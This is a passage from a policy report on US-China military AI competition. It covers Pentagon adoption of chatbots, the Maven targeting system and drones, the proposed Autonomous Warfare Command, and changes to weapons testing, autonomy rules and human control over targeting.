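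China's government also has domestic reasons for its defence spending, including raising soldiers' pay and keeping defence in step with economic growth. In both countries, then, the rival seems to affect which weapons officials want and how urgently they want them more than it affects the total budget.

### The missile gap as a precedent

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" was a political issue as well as an intelligence failure, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The United States was in fact well ahead, and it kept building missiles after discovering the mistake in 1961. People who think Washington exaggerates Chinese strength often have this episode in mind.

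Richardson's equations show how expensive it can be to overestimate a rival. In the earlier example, two states with a reaction of 0.3 each settle at 100. If one of them always believes its rival has 50% more than it really has, its reaction to the rival's true level rises to 0.45, and it settles at 340 and its rival at 280. If it believes the rival has twice as much, its effective reaction is 0.6 and spending never settles, although the rival is judging correctly and neither state has become more hostile. The misjudgment also harms the state that makes it, because its rival ends up with far more arms than before.

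Trump's claim that China spends over $4 trillion on its military is a much larger exaggeration than the missile gap. But the US Air Force believed in the Soviet lead in the 1950s, whereas the Pentagon's estimate of Chinese spending is at most about a tenth of Trump's. Military planners work from the Pentagon's estimates, and Congress has so far not provided the money that Trump used the claim to demand. The claim is therefore closer to the missile gap as a campaign issue than as a planning error.

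The comparison with the missile gap also fails because China's strength is real. The Soviet Union had hardly any of the missiles that Americans feared, while Chinese factories can already make autonomous weapons on a scale that the Pentagon cannot match, according to The New York Times. US officials may be right that the US trails China in some kinds of drone. The American build-up continued even after the US learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, so a more accurate picture of China might not reduce US spending either.

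A mistaken estimate would also take longer to discover now. Satellite photographs could show how few Soviet missiles there were, because a missile on its launch pad is a large object in a fixed place. They can also show how many drones are on an airfield, but not how well the drones' software picks targets. Published PLA contracts for military AI total $535.5 million but leave out most of China's spending on it, while some researchers suggested to The New York Times that the full amount is comparable with American spending. With estimates this far apart, officials could overestimate or underestimate the PLA's AI for years without anything obvious to correct them.

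## Whether AI is reaching the forces faster

Outsiders can see little of the PLA's AI, but US officials have released enough figures to compare results with most of the targets they have set since 2023 for getting AI and drones to units. US forces have adopted commercial software very quickly, while drones have arrived late and in smaller numbers than officials promised.

| Programme | Target | Result so far |
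|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand autonomous craft by August 2025 | Hundreds, according to press reports |
| Pace-Setting Projects | First demonstrations by July 2026 | Deadline missed |
| 30-day rule | New commercial models in users' hands within 30 days of release | Four days for one Gemini model |
| GenAI.mil | Access for about 3 million staff | 1.7 million have used it |
| Drone Dominance | About 340,000 small drones in two years from December 2025 | 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |

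Replicator is the easiest programme to judge because Kathleen Hicks set a target number and a deadline for it. No official announced that it had met the target when the deadline passed, and press reports at the time put the number of craft in the hundreds.

### Chatbots and Maven

James Mazol, deputy to the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. In early 2025, he said, roughly 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI, mostly models that its own laboratories had built (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

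GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of its December 2025 launch, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Its growth since the summer is unclear. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was already giving a figure of 1.7 million around the start of July, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Growth may have stopped, or officials may have kept repeating an old total. The headline of Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) suggests the total is old, unless the 2 million counts visits rather than people.

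Much of the Pentagon's use of AI is for paperwork. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI had greatly cut the time his staff need to write mandatory reports to Congress. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so AI could save a lot of time, but faster reporting is little evidence of how US forces would fight.

There is little evidence on whether the Pentagon is meeting Hegseth's 30-day rule. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reposted by ChinaTechNews, cites an unnamed official as saying that the Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Tools from new suppliers took much longer. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff did not get it until 31 August, almost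 seven months later. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that Grok arrived the same day, although MeriTalk had described it in February as already on the platform. These delays did not break the 30-day rule, which starts from a model's public release, but they show that the Pentagon can announce a tool months before staff can use it. ChatGPT and Grok are cleared only for unclassified work, and in September Mazol still described putting the newest models on the secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

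The Maven Smart System matters more for combat, and its use has also grown quickly, though published counts disagree. Mazol said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported just over 20,000 active users in March, four times as many as two years earlier. Officials may be counting everyone with an account in one case and regular users in the other, so the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend.

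Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven, and only on the secret network. A new licence opens it to the whole service, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines, roughly 3% of the active force, used it in one month that summer. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems across the Pentagon and is spreading into logistics and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

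### Small drones

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program buys cheap one-way attack drones through contests called Gauntlets. Soldiers fly the competing models, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. The drones in the first round were first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. The Pentagon calls the drones "AI-enabled", but it has not said how many can finish an attack without the pilot.

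Officials said in June that they had ordered 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. In August, the Drone Dominance programme's public order tracker showed only 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Suppliers were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, but after more than five they had delivered 60%, and only three of the eleven companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection.

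Roblin blames the slow first deliveries on a shortage of parts. US law bars the military from using the Chinese components that make Ukrainian and Russian drones so cheap, and American and European suppliers do not yet make enough motors, batteries and sensors to replace them. Ukraine and Russia each build millions of drones of this kind. The Pentagon knew about the shortage and placed the orders partly to persuade manufacturers to expand, so the slow deliveries are not proof that the plan has failed.

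The drones seem to be improving. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% flew 10 kilometres. In the second, over the summer, all 11 models that operators tested at long range reached 15 kilometres, as Harper reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners. It now aims for more than 200,000 by 2027, down from the 340,000 it first planned. Meeting even the lower goal would take some 110,000 more from the two remaining main rounds, beyond those already ordered or planned.

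Some larger craft have gone to the Middle East. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command, which runs operations there, more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were for defence against drones. The rest included over 1,300 long-range attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. These are closer to what Hicks had in mind for Replicator, but they reached a different theatre more than a year after her deadline.

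### The war with Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's biggest test so far. Stanley has said that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, and called this "using AI at scale".

According to official figures, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. The rate therefore fell to roughly 330 a day after the first day and stayed close to that for the rest of the 38 days. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's target list before the war.

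Software cannot have limited the rate. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reported. At that speed it could have proposed all 13,000 targets in 13 hours. People still had to check them, and commanders had a limited number of aircraft and missiles.

The gain was probably greater in labour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Work on each target also got faster. Stanley demonstrated Maven at a Palantir event and said the same task had once taken hours, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). All these claims come from people who run Maven or sell it. Nobody has published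 a comparison with similar strikes planned without AI, and counts of targets struck don't show how many were mistakes.

These officials described software that finds and ranks targets for people, who then send ordinary aircraft and missiles. None of them described weapons that choose their own targets.

The war also exposed the risk of running out of munitions, which faster targeting increases. Stanley said the Pentagon had tended to underestimate how long wars last, and he asked whether its supply chains could support a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days "over months, years". Officials found that they could not track their own munitions stocks well enough, and they now want Maven to help.

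### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, on 30 September 2026 in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer would lead it, and Hegseth wants it running by 1 October 2027. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

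A combatant command normally directs forces that the Army, Navy and other services equip. Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to have its own staff, budget, career paths and power to buy equipment, according to a memo quoted in Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*. Special Operations Command already works in a similar way. Ryan thinks the change could bring operators and manufacturers closer together, as Ukraine has done, so that designs change during the fighting.

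According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a combatant command on his own authority and tell Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the buying powers may need a new law. Trump could therefore open the command on time without the buying powers meant to make it faster.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA would create a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line but narrower buying powers. The House version has no such provision. In a memo published on 3 December, the Pentagon set a target of early January for choosing a commander to nominate and promised to work with Congress that month on legal authorities. But Mike Rogers, the head of the House Armed Services Committee, has signalled trouble for the plan, and Defense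 Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that its inclusion in the act looked doubtful. If the final act omits the provision, the Pentagon will have to seek those authorities from a Congress that Democrats control.

A small office under Owen West, who also directs the Defense Innovation Unit, is doing preparatory work through what Hegseth calls Project Agincourt. The office recommends where to invest and tests new ways of buying, while the services keep most of the money. It handled the deliveries to Central Command. Hegseth said it works by bringing soldiers together with entrepreneurs and moving "decisions and dollars" closer to the front, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

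The case for the command rests on the gap between a working prototype and mass production, which Hicks also blamed in 2023. A buyer with one budget could place larger and steadier orders than four or five services acting separately. The command could not by itself produce the motors and batteries that Drone Dominance lacks. It will open more than four years after Hicks launched Replicator, at the earliest.

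### What slows adoption

Pentagon officials now worry about computing power as much as paperwork. Mazol called it one of their biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Stanley said the spread of AI into every product "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough. The AI Arsenal would add secure computing, but the administration requested all the funding for it through a reconciliation bill that the administration has now given up on.

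The war took money from the same accounts that buy command software. It cost $34 billion to $42 billion more than planned operations, according to a CSIS estimate that Lackey cites. The Navy cut training exercises, flight hours and recruit instruction to cope. Congress has created a separate fund for software, but it is still a limited pilot.

Stanley said the Pentagon can now choose a supplier in days, where it once took months. But approval to run the software on a military network can still take up to 18 months, so the forces may wait a year or more to use it. Officials are testing AI agents that would fill in the compliance forms.

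The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, warned in 2026 that federal agencies buying AI lacked experts and were using contract methods designed for slower-moving products, Biometric Update reported. The GAO also found that the average time to deliver a major weapon rose in 2026 to more than 12 years, and it expects the average to rise further, according to Inkstick.

Arguments over suppliers have also taken up time. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now, so any contractor that had started replacing software had wasted the work. Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude, according to Newsmax, so a strict ban would have affected the system that the Pentagon most wants to expand.

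A GAO report published on 14 October 2026 gives the closest official look at individual projects. The auditors surveyed officials working on ten of them, out of more than 300 AI projects in the Pentagon, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Russian newspaper AiF described several:

- sensors for the Army's planned XM30 infantry vehicle that would spot and follow enemy drones;
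- software called CHAOS that would let air and sea drones from different makers work together;
- AI agents that Cyber Command is developing with Johns Hopkins University to combine data in one interface;
- a network of agents that the Marines are testing to help small units cut off from their headquarters make decisions.

According to AiF, only the intelligence agencies' software for finding military objects in satellite images and video was clearly in routine use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage.

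Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Finding these risks lets the teams fix them, but it also means that many of the projects need more work before units can rely on them. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon ran into difficulties while the council that shares advice on AI was not meeting, from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). They told the auditors that more cooperation would have helped, so in this case neglected oversight slowed adoption. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and the GAO's survey relied on officials' accounts of their own work.

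### What is visible of the PLA

The PLA has displayed a lot of hardware in parades and televised tests, but much less is visible with ordinary units. The Rocket Force's flights with the TB-001 drone show that the PLA can bring a private company's aircraft into service, but not how much of the flying or searching the software does.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether the PLA's operational units use AI for targeting as US commanders use Maven, or how long the PLA takes to get a purchase into use. China publishes no equivalent of the Drone Dominance order tracker, and no Chinese official has set a public goal like Replicator's against which outsiders could measure the PLA. The press therefore reports American delays but not Chinese ones, which can make the PLA look faster than it is, though the same secrecy could also hide real success.

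China has one advantage that outsiders can observe. Its factories make the cheap drone components that the Pentagon is not allowed to buy. The PLA could probably expand a fleet of small drones faster than the United States, even if its software were worse.

### Faster than in 2023

The Pentagon is clearly faster than it was in 2023 at giving its staff commercial software, and probably faster at buying small drones. Drone Dominance delivered 13,440 drones in less than six months, while Replicator delivered hundreds in two years, though many of Replicator's were larger and more complicated. Major weapons take longer than before. Counts of AI projects differ too much in scope to help settle the question. The Associated Press report of 2023 gave more than 800, and the GAO's gave more than 300. The only data series for the PLA covers published purchases, which rose between 2023 and 2024 but do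 not measure use.

Cheaper technology explains this pattern better than rivalry does. Every Pentagon programme faces the same Chinese rival, but the ones that moved quickly were mostly those where companies already had a product to sell. Chatbots were on the civilian market, and the war in Ukraine had shown how to make attack drones from hobby parts. New jets and ships had nothing comparable to build on. Speed also did not depend on how directly a programme was aimed at China. Hicks created Replicator specifically to counter China, and it fell short. Maven's users, by contrast, doubled in the months after a war with Iran began, and the Pentagon sent more than 1,400 attack drones and uncrewed vessels to the Middle East.

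Rivalry still matters, because low cost alone does not lead armed forces to adopt a technology. More than two years after commercial chatbots became available, only 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI. The number jumped after the Trump administration, which often cites China, made the tools available to everyone. The administration might have done the same for efficiency alone, as large companies have, so the jump does not show which motive drove the decision. Rivalry has also slowed the Pentagon in one respect, because distrust of China keeps American drone makers from using the cheapest parts.

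The Pentagon says it will now send more drones to Pacific Command, where no war is under way. If they arrive there as quickly as they reached Central Command, the case that rivalry with China drives fielding will be stronger.

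## Whether testing, review and human control have weakened

The Pentagon has fewer people checking its weapons and AI than in 2024, and officials can now waive or speed up more of the checks. The written rules have changed less. The public text of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has not changed since 2023, and the Trump administration has added some safeguards. Competition was the stated reason for only some of the changes. Most of the evidence comes from American auditors, courts and members of Congress, and China publishes nothing comparable.

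### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) would cover a drone that flies to a valley, looks for tanks and attacks any it finds, because the drone is armed. It does not cover unarmed scout drones, mines, cyber tools or software that is not itself a weapon. The Maven Smart System proposes targets but fires nothing, so it appears to fall outside the directive too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system.

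A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a given model do not. The Army's drone will attack any tank, so it is autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if an officer had sent it after one chosen column of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises a harder case, in which the column scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether they may then hunt for its tanks one by one.

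Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy them. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. The autonomous drone needs senior approval as well, in two rounds:

1. **Before formal development**, the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
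2. **Before fielding**, the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research undersecretary. The three officials now look at results, including how the drone performed under realistic conditions, whether engineers can reprogramme it quickly if it misbehaves, and whether its operators have proper training. Lawyers must have finished their review.

If the Army later gives the drone a substantially different algorithm, type of target or environment, it has to go through both rounds again.

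Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but not the senior approvals, as do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The other exemptions are for defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. These may protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed craft, but may attack only objects such as incoming missiles, not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive both rounds of approval "in cases of urgent military need".

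The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, and US policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the Pentagon could change that practice without breaking its own rule.

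Outsiders cannot judge how well the approvals work. Before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed after the revision.

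Some weapons may avoid the review because their makers and users keep them semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on what a military lets it do as well as on what it can do. A commander would need approval under the directive to let such a drone attack without an operator's decision, but might not need a new drone. As of July 2026, there were no reports of the US military fielding a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

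### The update due in September 2026

The 90 days that Trump gave Hegseth to update the directive ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though Hegseth could have met the deadline by issuing a restricted text. Congress should know either way, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons.

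It is also unclear whether the revision will loosen or tighten the policy. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump gave the speed at which AI is changing as his reason for the revision and ordered a new review every year. Soon after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). A revision could also make the policy stricter, for instance by covering targeting software, as CSIS wants. The reasons that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave senators in May suggest looser rules but do not settle the question.

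### What has changed since 2024

The safeguards around the directive have changed more than its text:

| Safeguard | 2024 | Latest position, to December 2026 | Official reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential policy | NSM-25, with layers of review before deployment | NSPM-11, with testing duties but without those layers | Barriers to adoption, and competitors with little regard for oversight |
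| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text | Same public text, update ordered | Rapid change in AI |
| Operational test office | 265 programmes on its list, 89 to 126 civilian posts | 173 programmes, 45 posts | Efficiency, faster fielding and savings |
| Responsible AI Division | 10 authorised posts | 3 of the 10 filled | Restructuring |
| Waivers | No central board | Monthly board can waive anything not in statute | A race with adversaries |
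| Counter-drone approvals | Services could repeat each other's safety reviews | Few repeat reviews, legal reviews in about 10 days | Defence of US airspace |
| Targeting doctrine | No chapter on AI's future role | New chapter foresees AI starting actions while people monitor | Speed of war and adversaries' AI |

Officials cited rivals as a reason for the changes in presidential policy, waivers and targeting doctrine. They gave other reasons for the staff cuts, which are the easiest changes to measure.

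### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over failed weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office, whose staff don't need the weapons to succeed, approves test plans for the largest programmes and others on its list, evaluates the results, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

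In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ordered an end to its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, but he did not mention China or AI.

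Published figures for the office's earlier size differ. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts that add up to 89 civilians before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, citing the same audit, gives the earlier number as 126, which fits the "nearly 100" lost posts in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official put the total at 94 staff, including military personnel. Even by GAO's lower count, the office had only about half its former civilian posts in January 2026.

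Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed. GAO's staff table implies that the load rose from about three programmes per civilian employee to nearly six, then fell to just under four if the list stayed at 173. These averages leave out contractors. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover or were working in unfamiliar fields, and for about two months they could not access the central, contractor-managed store of test data.

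The cut affects autonomous weapons directly, because Directive 3000.09 has the office set standards for testing them realistically and gives it a seat on the group that advises on senior approvals. But the office evaluates only weapons on its own list. As of February 2026, that list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. GAO raised the concern that the services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. An autonomous weapon developed this way must still pass tests, but the service that wants it may be the only body evaluating the results.

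Hegseth's argument has some support. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and many of the lost posts came back within eight months. But GAO also concluded that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Warren and her fellow signatories, who oppose the cuts, say that by May 2026 the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify them. They also found that by 31 July the office's website no longer had its unclassified annual reports, which were one of the few ways for the public to learn which weapons had performed badly.

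### Responsible AI

The Pentagon calls its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI" and has always presented it as a way to speed up adoption. In 2022 it set out 64 pieces of work, such as building tools for testing and monitoring. By April 2026, 29 were incomplete, according to Military Times. The division in charge could hire ten people and had filled three posts by February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was restructuring.

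That office also moved down the hierarchy in August 2025, when it began reporting to Michael instead of the deputy defence secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Michael now supervises the office that oversees responsible AI, runs the board that can waive requirements, and has a vote in the first round of approvals for autonomous weapons. He may use all three roles well, but the arrangement leaves fewer people in a position to disagree with him.

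Hegseth also changed the meaning of "responsible AI". In his January strategy, it includes using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Earlier guidance was mainly about testing, monitoring, oversight and working with allies.

In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, KJZZ reported. The principles come from a 2021 memo that officials treat as important but are not bound to follow. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow it.

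Haste under Trump doesn't explain all of the weakening, because the council that shares advice on responsible AI lapsed while Biden was still president. Officials blamed the lapse on other work, including guidance on generative AI. When GAO reported in October 2026, the council was meeting again but still had no charter setting how often it must meet.

### Counter-drone approvals and targeting doctrine

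Hegseth signed an order on 28 September 2026 to get defences against drones into use faster. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review that another has done for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of use, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

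Having to explain a refusal could push a cautious official towards approval. But the order is narrow. It covers defences, where delay can lead to deaths, and allows interim approvals only when tests point to low or manageable risk. It does not change the rules on when troops may use the equipment, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carried the Pentagon's announcement. Ending duplicate reviews probably reduces safety only slightly.

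The new targeting doctrine, which the Joint Staff approved in April 2026 without announcing it, matters more for human control. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public. The doctrine describes today's practice as one in which a human initiates each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

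This is a forecast in a chapter on the future, and it does not authorise anyone to field such a system. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so some of the work predates Trump's return. The spokesperson also pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm. Even so, the chapter tells officers what to expect, and programme managers may start building such systems before anyone has written the guidelines.

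### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic wanted to keep its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule did not allow such limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against both uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) instead describes Anthropic as seeking assurances and the government as refusing any restrictions. The accounts agree on which limits were in dispute but differ on who was trying to change the terms.

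In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens the security of the systems that depend on it. The government made two parallel designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals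 court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

The government's strongest argument is that troops who rely on a model in combat need to know that its maker cannot switch it off or change its behaviour, and that a private company has no democratic mandate to set limits on the armed forces. Anyone who accepts this could still object to the Pentagon penalising Anthropic by labelling it a risk. The Pentagon could instead have ended the contract and bought from one of the several companies that accepted its terms.

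Anthropic's limits would have gone beyond existing policy. Fully autonomous weapons are lawful in the United States and the directive allows them with approval, so "any lawful use" includes them. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but some large-scale collection of data about Americans may be legal. A contractual limit also could not have been waived by a Pentagon official alone. But it would have bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have turned to other suppliers for the same work.

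Trump's memorandum has since extended the outcome to AI companies generally by ordering an end to contracts with those that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House. AI companies can still test their models and warn the Pentagon about flaws, but those that want its business have little room to refuse a particular use.

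### Safeguards the administration and Congress have added

Some new rules expand oversight. The testing and accountability duties in NSM-11, summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026), are broader than those in Directive 3000.09 because they cover office software and intelligence tools as well as weapons. Whether they replace what NSM-25 required depends on people and money, which the Pentagon's responsible AI staff lack.

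The rule on AI-assisted software is more concrete. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used so that they can trace faults later, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Davies presented AI as a way to write software faster and the review as part of using it properly. The rule covers how teams write software, so it would not catch a targeting model that misidentifies trucks even though its code is correct.

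Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. It already required notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 and an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 added notice of any waiver issued under the directive. It is less clear whether the new provision would cover a decision by Michael's board to set aside the directive's requirements. The same act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the operational test office to do its job. Warren and the other signatories of the August letter say GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not complying.

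The Senate Armed Services Committee approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would also let the proposed command for robotic systems run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review. That could bring testers closer to the people who will use the weapons, but the same organisation would then both promote autonomous weapons and test them. The defence act was still unfinished in late November, so none of this was law.

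The law requires the test office to oversee major programmes. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the law should also explicitly require it to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, which are likely to include many new AI weapons.

### Errors and civilian harm

There is little evidence that weaker checks have already led to mistakes. The deadliest reported error of the Iran war was a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Pentagon announced an investigation. It is not publicly known whether AI had any part in choosing the target, and planners made similar mistakes long before AI because they relied on old maps or failed to notice that a building had changed use.

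A clearer case of AI choosing a target comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators steered it towards the station, and its software then appears to have picked the exact target, probably propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Investigators inferred this from the wreckage, which included an Nvidia computer. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station, so the deaths do not show that software mistook civilians for soldiers. They do show that software can determine exactly what a weapon hits even when people make most of the decision.

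Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 strikes on Iran were mistakes, so American figures would not reveal a pattern of errors even if one existed. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 mistaken strikes, and 0.1% would mean 13. The public cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, and Pentagon officials may not be able to either if they don't record which suggestions came from software. That is more plausible because three officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

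### What is known about testing in the PLA

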